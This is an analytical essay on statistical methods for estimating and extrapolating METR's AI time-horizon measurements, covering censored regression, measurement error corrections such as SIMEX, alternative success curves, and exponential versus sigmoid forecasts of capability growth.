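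The errors no longer need to be normal, and their spread can change from date to date, within limits. They only need a median of zero at every date. Amemiya suggests running this method alongside Tobit as a check. If the two estimates differ by more than sampling error would explain, Tobit's assumption of normal errors or constant spread is probably wrong.

A serious drawback of the estimator for this problem is that once the median system at some date lies above the limit, readings from that date add no information about the slope, because every line above the limit fits them equally well. Powell's proof that the estimator works requires enough observations with a median inside the scale. He notes that if every reading is at the limit, all lines that stay beyond it fit equally well. In the worked example, the estimator returns the correct four months using only the early systems, so a hundred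 more systems recorded at 16 hours would not make the estimate more precise.

Powell's estimator is also harder to compute, because the sum it minimises can have several local minima and has corners where ordinary optimisation methods can fail. In *Two-Step Quantile Estimation for the Censored Regression Model*, Powell proposed first determining which observations have a median inside the scale, then fitting the line, to reduce the original version's bias in small samples. *Estimating censored regression models in the presence of nonparametric multiplicative heteroskedasticity* (2000) reports that the estimator has failed in some applications because the usable observations did not vary enough to determine the slope. METR's chart has few leading systems per date, often only one, so a "median system" is hard to identify. For these data, I expect Powell's method to be more useful for flagging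 possible problems than as the main estimate.

### Reporting only what the readings force

The econometrician Charles Manski has spent much of his career studying what an analyst can conclude without assuming a shape for the unobserved part of a distribution. In his approach, called partial identification, the analyst first finds every value of the unknown quantity that is compatible with the data alone, which is usually a range. Each further assumption narrows the range, so readers can see how much of the conclusion comes from the data and how much from the assumption. In *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003), Manski stated the trade-off as a law that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger.

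In the worked example, the horizon was 1 hour in month 0 and at least 16 hours in month 24. It doubled at least four times in 24 months, so the average doubling time was six months or less. The readings set no minimum doubling time, because the last horizon could be any length from 16 hours up. If we assume that growth never slowed after the first year, the maximum falls to four months. If we assume that the growth rate stayed constant, the doubling time is exactly four months, which is the Tobit estimate. Without such assumptions, the upper limit on doubling time loosens as time passes. If the suite still recorded "at least 16" in month 36, the same four doublings would be spread over three years, and the maximum would rise to nine months.

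The same arithmetic works on METR's results. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in the spring of 2025, and Mythos Preview followed about a year later with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. If we take o3's figure as exact and ignore the change of task suite, the horizon doubled between 2.2 and 4.9 times in the year, or once every 2.4 to 5.4 months. Since the 55 hours depends on the shape of METR's curve, a cautious analyst would use only the lower end of the interval and say that the horizon doubled at least every 5.4 months on average. If o3's true horizon was twice the estimate, at the upper end of its margin of error, that becomes about ten months. Ten months is probably too long, because the two systems were tested on many of the same tasks and so probably share some of their error.

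A range this wide is still enough to reject a claim that progress stopped in 2025, but it can't distinguish a steady trend from an accelerating one.

### Wide readings and joint models

Entering Mythos Preview's result as "at least 16 hours" in a Tobit model would rule out 15 hours and treat 17 hours as no more likely than 1,000. A bell curve on the logarithmic scale, centered on the fitted 17.4 hours with each half scaled separately to match METR's interval, instead puts about 40% of the probability below 16 hours and very little above 100.

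It is better to enter such a reading as an estimate with its own measurement error than to discard it or treat it as a sharp boundary. Each system then contributes a normal density with variance σ² + s², where σ is the scatter of real systems around the trend and s is the uncertainty of that system's measurement. For an early system with a margin of error of a factor of two, s is about half a doubling. For Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, it is about 0.9 doublings. If real systems scatter little, Opus 4.6 has about a third of the early system's weight in fitting the line, so its reading pulls the trend only weakly towards 12 hours. The suite provides little information about horizons beyond 30 hours, so it would be sensible to make the upper half of the distribution wider than METR's interval implies.

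This treatment still assumes the systems' errors are independent, which is a flaw because all the systems attempted the same tasks. The remedy is to fit the passes and failures directly in one model, instead of fitting horizons first and then a trend.

Nguyen and Fithian have built most of such a model for METR's 228 tasks and 26 systems. The log odds that system j passes task i are

α_j − βθ_i

where α_j is the system's ability, θ_i is the task's difficulty, and β is a slope that all systems share. A task's difficulty depends on its human time, on the family it belongs to, and on a remainder of its own. The model also allows for the fact that repeated runs of one system on one task tend to end the same way. Nguyen and Fithian use release dates only to plot the results. To estimate a trend, an analyst would add one more line:

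α_j = a + bx_j + e_j

Each system's results then affect the estimates for the others. If much weaker systems have already passed a task that METR rates at 20 hours, the estimate of its difficulty falls, and a strong system's high total score implies less ability. The shared slope helps near the ceiling, where a slope fitted to one system alone would depend on a handful of long tasks. No special rule is needed at 16 hours, because when a system passes nearly everything, the likelihood becomes almost flat towards higher abilities and the uncertainty widens automatically.

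Nguyen and Fithian found that their model predicts held-out results better than METR's approach, but much of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so this is weak evidence that it does better for the most capable systems. Adding dates to the model also risks circular reasoning. A perfect score alone gives no finite estimate of a system's ability, but the joint model would produce one by using the trend. A forecaster who then treated that estimate as further evidence for the trend would be counting the same evidence twice. Similarly, if every system fails a task, the results show only that the task is hard, so its estimated difficulty comes mostly from how long it takes humans.

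The experiment by Koedel and Betts suggests a way to choose between these methods. An analyst could take METR's results for systems released up to mid-2025, remove every task longer than about 30 minutes, and use each method to estimate the trend from the remaining tasks. The analyst could then compare each estimate with the trend from the full suite, which measured those systems well below its ceiling.

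## How far reported time horizons depend on modelling choices

An analyst who turns passes and failures into a time horizon has to choose a curve, a set of tasks and a human time for each task. These choices hardly mattered while the best systems were far below the ceiling of METR's task suite. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (20 March 2026) tests how much they matter near the ceiling by refitting the same data with eleven other curves and several other changes. It concentrates on Claude Opus 4.6, then the system closest to the ceiling. Most of the changes lower that system's 50% horizon from the published 12 hours, and many raise its 80% horizon.

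### A penalty on steep curves

METR's method is to choose the horizon h and slope b that make a system's results most probable. Until 3 March 2026, its software instead maximised

C × log-likelihood − b²

with C set to 10. The second term is a regularisation penalty, which counts against a steep curve even when the data support one. It made every curve slightly too shallow. METR fixed the mistake by raising C to 100,000, which leaves the penalty with no practical effect.

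A shallow curve lengthens the horizon of a strong system because most of the suite's tasks are much shorter than that horizon. Suppose the data establish only that a system completes 82% of one-hour tasks, which is what METR's curve gives for Opus 4.6. The curve then falls to 50% at 8.4 hours if its slope is 0.7, at 12 hours if it is 0.6, and at almost 20 hours if it is 0.5. For a weak system, most tasks are longer than the horizon, so a shallower curve shortens the horizon.

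The correction lowered recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier systems less. It generally raised 80% horizons. If horizons double every four months, a 20% reduction equals a little over a month of progress.

### Why failing easy tasks can lengthen the horizon

AI systems occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them, and a logistic curve gives such failures very low probability. If the curve gives a 99.9% chance of success and the system fails, the log-likelihood drops by as much as it would for ten failures at even odds. A flatter curve reduces this penalty by giving a lower success rate on short tasks, but it also gives a higher one on very long tasks. Failures on 50-hour and 100-hour tasks would lower that end of the curve, but METR's suite has no tasks that long. The curve therefore stays flat and crosses 50% at a longer task length.

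METR demonstrated the effect by editing Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. Although the edited record is strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. These figures imply that the slope of the fitted curve rose from about 0.6 to between 0.9 and 1. On a 30-hour task, the original curve gives a 37% chance of success and the new one about 24%, and there are too few very long tasks to tell which estimate is more accurate. The same edit did not substantially change any other system's 50% horizon.

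Some of METR's eleven alternative curves allow more for slips on easy tasks. One multiplies the logistic curve by 0.995, so that it predicts at least one failure in 200 attempts however short the task is. Another minimises squared error instead of maximising likelihood, which penalises a failure where the curve predicted near-certain success four times as heavily as one where it predicted even odds, rather than ten times. A third uses the Weibull curve from survival analysis and treats a failure as a death. Others follow the success rates directly without assuming a formula, for example with a rolling average over tasks within a factor of two in length. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable alternatives give time horizons that differ by about 1.5-fold at 50% success and twofold at 80%.

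To compare the curves, METR left out one family of tasks at a time, refitted each curve to the rest and scored its predictions for the missing family. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all systems predicted best, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each system adds more noise than information. METR's figures imply that this curve puts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at roughly 8 hours 20 minutes, about 30% below the published estimate. This is a fairly weak reason to prefer the lower number, because the Weibull curve and most of the other logistic fits predicted about as well, and so few tasks take more than eight hours that the comparison barely tests the curves at 12 hours. METR also cautions that it did not spend long on each method and may have configured some of them badly.

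### The choice of tasks

About 15% of the suite is public, including all five RE-Bench machine-learning problems. Developers could have trained on these tasks, so METR also calculated horizons from the private tasks alone. Most systems' 50% horizons rose or fell by no more than 5–10%. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Nearly all of that drop comes from RE-Bench. Claude Opus 4.5 had success rates of 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% on four of its problems, and Opus 4.6 scored 100%, 100%, 86% and 100% on the same four. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. The problems involve optimisation, such as making a program run faster, and Opus 4.6 also does well on similar tasks in Anthropic's tests. METR therefore thinks the scores are legitimate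 and that the drop shows how far a few tasks can move a horizon. Even so, there is reason to expect performance closer to the private-task figure on other kinds of eight-hour tasks.

METR considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty, ahead of the choice of curve. Tasks of the same length differ in topic and messiness, and because the suite is so small, the result depends heavily on which kinds happen to be common at each length. METR's bootstrap interval for Opus 4.6, which covers a twelvefold range, reflects some of this uncertainty. Estimates from reasonable alternative methods generally fall inside it. But the bootstrap draws only on tasks METR has already built, so the interval doesn't reflect how the system would do on 50-hour tasks or on kinds of work the suite leaves out.

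### Error in the human times

METR's curve treats each task's human time as exact. By comparing different people's times on the same task, METR estimated that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of about three of the true time. For experts' estimates, the factor is four. Averaging four successful attempts would reduce the factor of three to about 1.6, but only about five of the 30 longest tasks had timed human completions, according to a comment by a statistician who works with METR on Jonas Moss's *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026).

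Errors in METR's task-length ratings do not cancel out, even if they are random. If METR rates a three-hour task at ten hours and a system passes it, the data show a success at ten hours. If METR rates a ten-hour task at three hours and the system fails it, the data show a failure at three hours. Both errors make success appear to depend less on task length, which flattens the curve. The tasks with the longest ratings are also the ones whose length METR is most likely to have overestimated. Together, these effects make the strongest systems' 50% horizons too long and their 80% horizons too short.

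As a simple check, METR lowered every task-length rating above eight hours to eight. Recent systems' 50% horizons fell by only 10–15%, so gross overestimates of the longest tasks' lengths are probably not the main reason for the long horizons. Some of the new horizons still exceeded eight hours, which is longer than any task in the edited data, so those values depend entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

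METR also used SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Nobody can remove the unknown errors from the human times, but an analyst can add more error, see how the horizon changes and work backwards. METR added random errors in steps, where a level of λ = 1 adds as much variance as it thinks the data already contain. It created 200 altered datasets at each level, refitted the horizons and described the results with

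horizon at λ = observed horizon × exp(kλ)

Setting λ to −1 then gives an estimate for data with no error. For Opus 4.6, the estimate is 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% below the observed horizon of 12 hours. This implies a k of about 0.45, so doubling the error variance would lengthen the observed horizon to about 19 hours.

The correction is an extrapolation, because METR can simulate only positive values of λ. If the relation were a straight line through the same two points, 12 hours at λ = 0 and 19 hours at λ = 1, the error-free horizon would be about 5 hours instead of 7.6. The simulations also varied widely, with a 95% range from no change in the horizon to a 150% increase when the added error was similar in size to the existing error. METR concludes that removing the error might cut the horizon by about 30%, but it cannot rule out a cut of anywhere from 0% to 60%.

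METR applied SIMEX to several curves, with these results for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon:

| Curve | All tasks | Change from SIMEX | Private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slopes | 7 h 38 min | −36% | 5 h 20 min |
| Logistic × 0.995 | 7 h 4 min | −37% | 5 h 9 min |
| Logistic, shared slope | 7 h 51 min | −6% | 5 h 36 min |
| Weibull | 6 h 49 min | −39% | 5 h 13 min |

After the correction, the four curves agree to within about an hour. The shared-slope estimate barely changes, presumably because the errors mainly flatten each system's own slope. SIMEX failed for one of the curves without a fixed formula because some of the altered datasets gave success rates that never crossed 50%. The correction had little effect on 50% horizons for systems older than Opus 4.5.

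Neither seven hours nor five should be treated as the corrected answer, because METR had no way to include failed human attempts in this analysis, and ErnestScribbler's results show that counting them would push horizons back up. Other conventions also affect horizons. In its January note, METR says that using the ordinary average of people's times instead of the geometric mean would raise the averages by about 25%. Timing top engineers instead of its contractors would lower them.

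### Letting difficulty bend

METR's logistic curves assume that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Going from 3 to 30 minutes should add as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's results. They used the shared-slope logistic curve as their baseline, which beat METR's standard method on 11 of their 12 measures of predictive accuracy.

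Their first model replaces the straight line with a monotone spline, a smooth curve of joined pieces that can flatten but never fall. All systems share the same spline. METR tried splines in March, but they did not beat the shared-slope curve, probably because METR fitted a separate spline to each system.

Nguyen and Fithian's second model is the item response model, with a shared spline linking the time tasks take humans to their average difficulty. Because tasks of the same length can still differ in difficulty, the model averages a system's success rate over the spread of difficulties at each length. The system's horizon is the length at which this average crosses 50%.

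The 80% horizon depends heavily on whether an analyst takes that average. In a similar model, Moss found that a system's 80% horizon for a task of typical difficulty is about ten times its 80% horizon for a randomly chosen task. For one system, probably Opus 4.5, Moss's model gave about 110 minutes for the typical task and 5 minutes for the random one, while METR published 42 minutes. METR researchers replied that their method comes closer to the random-task definition. The statistician who works with METR had used the random-task definition in another model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent systems.

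Nguyen and Fithian tested their models by dividing the task families into five groups, fitting to four and predicting the fifth, and repeating this until each group had been left out once. They used four scores, each with three ways of weighting the tasks. Two scores are for the predicted success rates at all task lengths, and two are for the horizons themselves. At the 50% level, the penalty is 0.5 for each failure on a task shorter than the horizon and for each success on a longer one. At the 80% level, the penalty is 0.8 for a failure on a shorter task and 0.2 for a success on a longer one. Both models beat the baseline on all 12 combinations of score and weighting, although the differences for most individual systems were within the margin of error.

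The spline is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so longer tasks in that range are only slightly more difficult for AI. A small gain in ability can therefore raise a system's estimated horizon from a few minutes to nearly half an hour. The two new statistical models substantially changed the estimates for six systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, moving some outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the baseline and both new models give nearly the same estimates.

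### Whether a horizon measures ability

Even a precise horizon may not measure what readers want to know. Statisticians call this a question of construct validity, meaning whether a quantity captures the concept it is supposed to represent, in this case the ability to do software work. Nguyen and Fithian set out five conditions for it:

- The tasks represent the real work of interest.
- One number for a system's ability and one for a task's difficulty are enough to predict success.
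- Human time has the same meaning across tasks, and evaluators measure it well.
- Human time predicts how difficult a task is for AI.
- Equal ratios of human time mean equal steps in difficulty.

Nguyen and Fithian take the first three assumptions as given and test the last two. METR's own estimates of error in the human times give some reason to doubt the third. The fourth holds well across the software suite but is weak for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. It fails more seriously outside that suite. METR found little correlation between human time and AI success on tasks that involve understanding videos, and its January note cites an OpenAI test in which the price of freelance software jobs did not correlate with a model's success rate.

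The fifth condition fails because of the flat stretch. A rise from 3 to 30 minutes looks the same on METR's chart as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, but the first rise represents a much smaller gain in ability.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the ability scores from their second model without converting them into hours. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be an exact match). The second model's own horizons matched METR's less closely. The flat stretch affects only part of the suite, while a system's ability score depends on its results across all the tasks. So METR's chart seems to track ability well even where its labels in hours are wrong.

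That agreement may not hold if METR extends the suite. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty could flatten or steepen again beyond 30 hours, and that checks on METR's standard curve would not reveal the change. They recommend publishing a plot of difficulty against human time alongside any new horizons. Kinniment and colleagues included an appendix on time-horizon diagnostics with METR's November measurements.

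### What survives the refits

The doubling time changes little under any of these methods. ErnestScribbler finds that it changes by less than 10% in every variation tested. Moss's estimate of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1) is close to METR's. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* also finds a doubling time of roughly four months for 18 systems, using isotonic regression, which assumes only that success rates never rise as tasks get longer. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the whole trend line up or down but leaves the doubling time unchanged.

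The horizon of any one recent system is much less certain. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is 12 hours on METR's standard method and 5 hours 20 minutes with SIMEX on private tasks only. The two estimates differ by about 1.2 doublings, or nearly five months of progress at a four-month doubling time. The system's 80% horizon is no more certain. Small differences between leading systems mean little, and METR says in its January note that it makes little sense to care whether a system is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

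Errors that grow with task length could still change the doubling time. According to the same note, METR's Tom Cunningham pointed out that a consistent error in the ratings of the longer tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises the related possibility that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, but the available data are not enough to test this.

Errors in METR's ratings could greatly change a doubling time estimated over a short period. From OpenAI's o3 to Opus 4.6, the best horizon rose from 110 minutes to 12 hours in about ten months, doubling every 3.7 months. If the ratings made the later horizon twice as long as it should be but left the earlier one correct, the doubling time would be 5.8 months, much closer to the seven-month trend of earlier years.

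## Extrapolating past the highest measurable level

A forecast that AI will complete month-long software tasks by a certain date rests on two extrapolations. The first is from shorter tasks to longer ones for a single system. METR's suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so any success rate for a 100-hour task assumes that the curve fitted to shorter tasks keeps its shape, and that longer tasks differ from shorter ones only in length. The second is from past systems to future ones, and it assumes that horizons will keep growing at a known pace from a known starting point. The two are easy to confuse on METR's chart because the horizons near the top already depend on the assumed curve, so a trend line through them does too.

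### From shorter tasks to longer ones

The simplest explanation of why success falls with task length is that a system has the same chance of failing in every minute of work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed this constant-hazard model, with work measured in human time. The chance of completing a task of human time t is

S(t) = (1/2)^(t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon. It acts like the half-life of a radioactive substance. A system with a 12-hour horizon completes half of all 12-hour tasks, a quarter of 24-hour tasks and an eighth of 36-hour tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate.

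The formula treats a long task as a series of smaller ones, where failing any one means failing the whole task. It holds only if the failure rate per minute of human time is constant and the system cannot repair earlier mistakes. The 80% horizon is then always 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best system when Ord wrote, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which is close to 0.32 given the noise. The ratio for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 0.1, much further from the predicted value.

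In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard after seeing METR's data refitted with a Weibull curve:

S(t) = (1/2)^((t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is the constant-hazard model. When k is below 1, the failure rate appears to fall as a task goes on. The estimates of k for AI systems were all below 1 and clustered around 0.6, while the estimate for people was about 0.37.

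The choice of curve matters most beyond the end of the suite. In the table below, all three curves give Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 12 hours, and the last two also match its published 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes:

| Human time of the task | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.49 | METR's logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% | 81% | 82% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30 hours | 18% | 34% | 37% |
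| 100 hours | 0.3% | 14% | 22% |

At 30 hours the Weibull and logistic curves differ by 3 percentage points, which is far too little to detect with METR's few long tasks. At 100 hours they differ by 8 points. They also diverge on very short tasks, where Ord reports that the fitted Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the logistic curve does. The results so far cannot settle which curve is right. The logistic fits slightly better overall, but Ord leans towards the Weibull because it seemed more plausible beforehand.

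### What happens inside a task

If a system's failure rate fell as it worked on a long task, a system that survived the first few hours would probably finish. But averages over a test suite can suggest a falling rate even when the rate is constant on every task. Suppose a system has a half-life of 100 hours on half of all tasks, which are easy for it, and one hour on the other half. It completes 75% of one-hour tasks. With the same constant failure rate on every task, it would complete only 5% of ten-hour tasks, but it actually completes 47%, because it still finishes nearly all the easy ones.

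Zhao shows that when the slope of METR's curve is 1 or less, as it is for Opus 4.6, tasks with a constant failure rate can reproduce the curve exactly, provided they differ enough in difficulty. Tasks on which the failure rate rises can also reproduce it. The averages therefore can't be used to distinguish between these explanations, and more data of the same kind would not help.

Running a system on the same task more than once can help show whether its failure rate changes during the task. If the rate is constant, passing the same task twice is as likely as passing one equally hard task of twice the length. Passing twice is less likely if the rate falls, because the system has to get through the risky opening twice, and more likely if the rate rises. Zhao applied this comparison to METR's results and found no evidence of a falling rate. For nine of the ten strongest systems in the current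 data, the main analysis pointed to a rising rate, but none of the ten showed this clearly when Zhao used only tasks with timed human attempts.

Even that comparison assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task. Zhao tested this assumption with chains of arithmetic in which each step used the previous result and a 24-step task was exactly the first half of a 48-step task. In the first experiment, the open model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to 48. Three more experiments, one on a different model, found the same kind of drop. Much of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

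These are artificial tasks, and nobody has shown that the opening of a 100-hour software project is harder for AI than a ten-hour project. But a benchmark that records only whether a system finished couldn't detect such an effect, because the only visible result would be success falling faster with task length. Extrapolating to longer tasks therefore requires evidence from longer tasks, or at least from checkpoints within them. Even within METR's suite, difficulty doesn't rise steadily with task length, as shown by the flat stretch Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes.

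### Whether a month of work is one task

Cotra observes that work becomes easier to divide the longer it gets, which raises a more basic doubt about whether month-long tasks exist in the sense that one-hour tasks do. An eight-hour job such as writing a simple browser game is still awkward to divide, because the game's logic, graphics and controls keep affecting one another. Cotra suspects that most large software projects are really collections of tasks that each take a few weeks, though a mathematician's year on a hard conjecture may be a single task.

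In the extreme version of this argument, a system that could consistently complete 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size. Some copies would plan and assign the work, others would do it, and good records would replace one worker's memory of the whole project. Going from 80 hours to 8,000 would then require no new ability, so a "time horizon" in that range would mean little. There is some evidence in this direction. Agents have written a browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. In March 2026, Cotra thought horizons on such precisely specified work already exceeded 100 hours.

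Cotra doubts the extreme version is right, because people on a project benefit from understanding the bigger picture, much of which never gets into the written plan. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that understanding might itself take two months, so the planning would still be a long task.

Reliability is a further obstacle. If a project has 12 pieces of 80 hours each and a system completes any piece half the time, it gets all 12 right at the first attempt once in 4,096 projects. If a check catches every failed piece and the system gets up to five independent attempts at each, the chance of finishing rises to 68%. But attempts at the same task are far from independent, as METR's repeated runs show. If the system always succeeds at half the pieces and always fails at the rest, retrying doesn't help.

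One of Zhao's results suggests that dividing work can help when intermediate results can be checked. When Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a new task, with the correct value from step 24, its error rate returned to about that of a short task. Software projects seldom have a verified answer at the halfway point, although good tests can partly substitute for one.

A colleague of Cotra has proposed measuring a task's difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need to complete it. By that measure, a job that splits into a thousand independent pieces would count as short, while the year-long conjecture might still count as long. Until evaluators adopt such a measure, a forecast of a 160-hour horizon is ambiguous unless the forecaster specifies whether the work can be divided.

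### Twelve months on from 16 hours

Extrapolating over time starts with simple arithmetic. If the best horizon is H and it doubles every d months, then after m months it is

H × 2^(m/d)

Take Claude Mythos Preview's 16 hours in March 2026 as the starting point. With the seven-month doubling time of 2019 to 2025, 12 months bring 1.7 doublings and a horizon of 52 hours. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the pace METR reported in November 2026, they bring 3.3 doublings and 161 hours. Starting from the ends of METR's interval for Mythos Preview widens the range:

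| Horizon at the start | After 12 months, doubling every 7 months | After 12 months, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 28 hours | 86 hours |
| 16 hours | 52 hours | 161 hours |
| 55 hours | 180 hours | 554 hours |

The lowest figure is less than one 40-hour working week and the highest is about 14. The starting point contributes a factor of 6.5 to this twentyfold range, and the doubling time contributes a factor of 3.1. Better measurements of today's best systems would therefore improve a one-year forecast more than a more precise estimate of the doubling time would. For forecasts more than about 20 months ahead, the doubling time is the larger source of uncertainty.

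The range combines the extremes of both inputs, so it is wider than a 95% interval would be if their errors were independent. It is too narrow in another respect, because every figure in the table is based on a doubling time that stays constant for the whole year.

### Growth that speeds up

On a faster-than-exponential curve, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling from 16 hours takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon after a year is 167 hours, compared with 128 hours for steady four-month doublings. A saturated test suite could not detect that difference. After three years, the horizons are about 60 million hours and 8,192 hours, and after 40 months the faster curve reaches infinity.

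An infinite horizon only means that a system's success rate never drops below 50%, however long the task. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* finds this implausible for METR's measure because even people succeed less often on longer tasks. It instead proposes a human-relative horizon, the longest task on which a system succeeds more often than the people METR hired. The fitted success rate for those people falls to 22% on 16-hour tasks, so beating them on long tasks is easier than succeeding half the time.

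For systems up to late 2025, this human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon. The analysis compared an exponential curve with a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a finite date, using a score that penalises the hyperbola's extra parameter. The hyperbola received 99% of the weight on the human-relative measure and 45%, close to a tie, on METR's.

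The 99% is weaker evidence than it looks. It depends heavily on which of a small number of systems the analyst includes, and METR distrusts the human success rates because the people had little incentive to persist with long tasks. The measure also becomes unreliable when a system's curve is nearly parallel to the human one, because the curves could then cross almost anywhere. In a comment titled *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a reader objects to one such result, which is more than 800,000 years, and suspects that it was caused by poor performance on some much shorter tasks. Such failures flatten a system's curve, as they did for Opus 4.6.

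### Growth that levels off

All exponential growth ends eventually, and the usual model of how it ends is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts out exponential and flattens towards a final level. The difficulty is that the early part of the curve contains almost no information about that level. Below, horizons start at one hour and at first double every four months. One column continues exponentially, and the others level off at 1,000 and 100 hours:

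| Month | Exponential (hours) | Final level 1,000 (hours) | Final level 100 (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 16 | 16 | 16 | 14 |
| 24 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
| 32 | 256 | 204 | 72 |
| 40 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

The curves differ by less than METR's margin of error for a single system up to month 16, but by a factor of 11 by month 40. On its results page, METR says it doesn't fit a sigmoid partly because small differences in early data can yield "wildly different asymptotes" (final levels).

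A test's ceiling can also produce a sigmoid when growth is steady. With Opus 4.6's slope, a system with an 8-hour horizon completes 50% of eight-hour tasks. As its horizon doubles to 16, 32, 64 and 128 hours, its success rate on those tasks rises to 60%, 70%, 78% and 84%. The gains shrink because no score can exceed 100%. A sigmoid would also fit data that records every horizon above 16 hours as 16 hours, and the curve would level off at the test's limit.

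Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid to METR's horizons for 15 leading systems released up to November 2025. They put the inflection, where the curve stops steepening, at 6 June 2025. Their curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. As they acknowledge, this comparison is unfair. They minimised error in the horizons themselves, which gives the most recent systems nearly all the influence on the fit, while METR minimised error in the logarithms. Their curve also has an extra parameter, and they tested it only on the data they had fitted it to.

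The curve soon failed on new data. Its inflection is in mid-2025, when the best horizon was about two hours. A sigmoid reaches half its final level at the inflection, so the fit implies a final level of roughly four hours. Less than two weeks after the paper's date, METR published an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) cites this as its main example of forecasters announcing a levelling-off too early.

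Ge and colleagues offer a second model, which multiplies the ability of the underlying language model by a boost from training it to reason step by step. Each factor follows its own sigmoid. They prove that a product of such curves, with inflections spaced over time, grows roughly exponentially until the last one flattens. If this model is right, the steady trend has depended on new techniques, and forecasting it means judging whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning will arrive. When fitted to METR's data, the model matches the exponential trend until about July 2026 and then levels off. METR was still reporting rapid improvement in November, which counts against that date, though four months is a short test. The model does show that exponential forecasts are fragile, which Ge and colleagues say was their aim.

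*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recommends Lindy's law for a forecaster who has no theory of what drives the trend. Lindy's law is the rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If a trend has lasted n years, the chance that it lasts at least x more is n/(n + x). If AI's rapid progress is dated from 2019, it has lasted seven years and has a 22% chance of ending within two more. The estimate depends heavily on what counts as the trend. The faster pace began only around 2024, so by the same formula it has a one-in-three chance of ending within a year and an even chance of ending within two.

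### Capability has no scale with equal steps

Calling AI progress "exponential" or a "slowdown" requires comparing the sizes of steps, but Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has steps of known size. Each degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature, but each extra hour of time horizon, or each doubling, may not be the same increase in ability. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon more than twice as long as Opus 4.5's, so if ability were proportional to the horizon, the improvement between them would exceed all earlier progress in AI combined, which Lewis finds implausible.

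Taking the logarithm of the horizon makes the steps look more reasonable, but it also turns the exponential into a straight line. Lewis finds that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 6 percentage points on METR's suite, so the same progress can look like steady gains in test scores. The exponential may arise because the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially as the task gets harder for them.

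This objection undermines statements such as "twice as capable", but many forecasts are unaffected. A prediction that the best horizon will pass 100 hours by a given date is right or wrong whatever the true scale of ability, because changing the scale doesn't change when a system passes that threshold. The scale does matter for extrapolation, because "the same pace as before" means different things on different scales. For example, progress of 6 points per doubling would take a system from 90% to a perfect score in less than two doublings, after which the score could not rise.

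Lewis also questions the speed-up of 2024. METR's shortest tasks are single steps, while most of the longer ones combine many. If a system completes each step of a ten-step task 90% of the time, it completes the whole task 35% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the whole task 60% of the time. Scores on multi-step tasks therefore differ more between systems, and steady progress would seem to accelerate as the best systems moved on to those tasks. Lewis notes that METR's trend steepens at about this point. Other measures also show an acceleration, including one from the research group Epoch AI that combines several mathematics tests, but Lewis suspects that a similar change in the tests affects them. This explanation fits the data, but reasoning models arrived at the same time and may have caused a real acceleration. If Lewis is right, the faster doubling time partly reflects the tasks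 in the suite, and a forecast for a new suite should give more weight to the slower one.

### Whether the trend overstates or understates ability

Nathan Witkin argues in Transformer that METR overestimates how long tasks take humans. METR paid people by the hour, with bonuses for speed that most could not expect to win. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, these workers spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. An error shared by every task would not affect the doubling time, but Witkin thinks real experts would save far more time on long tasks than on short ones, so correcting the estimates would make growth look slower.

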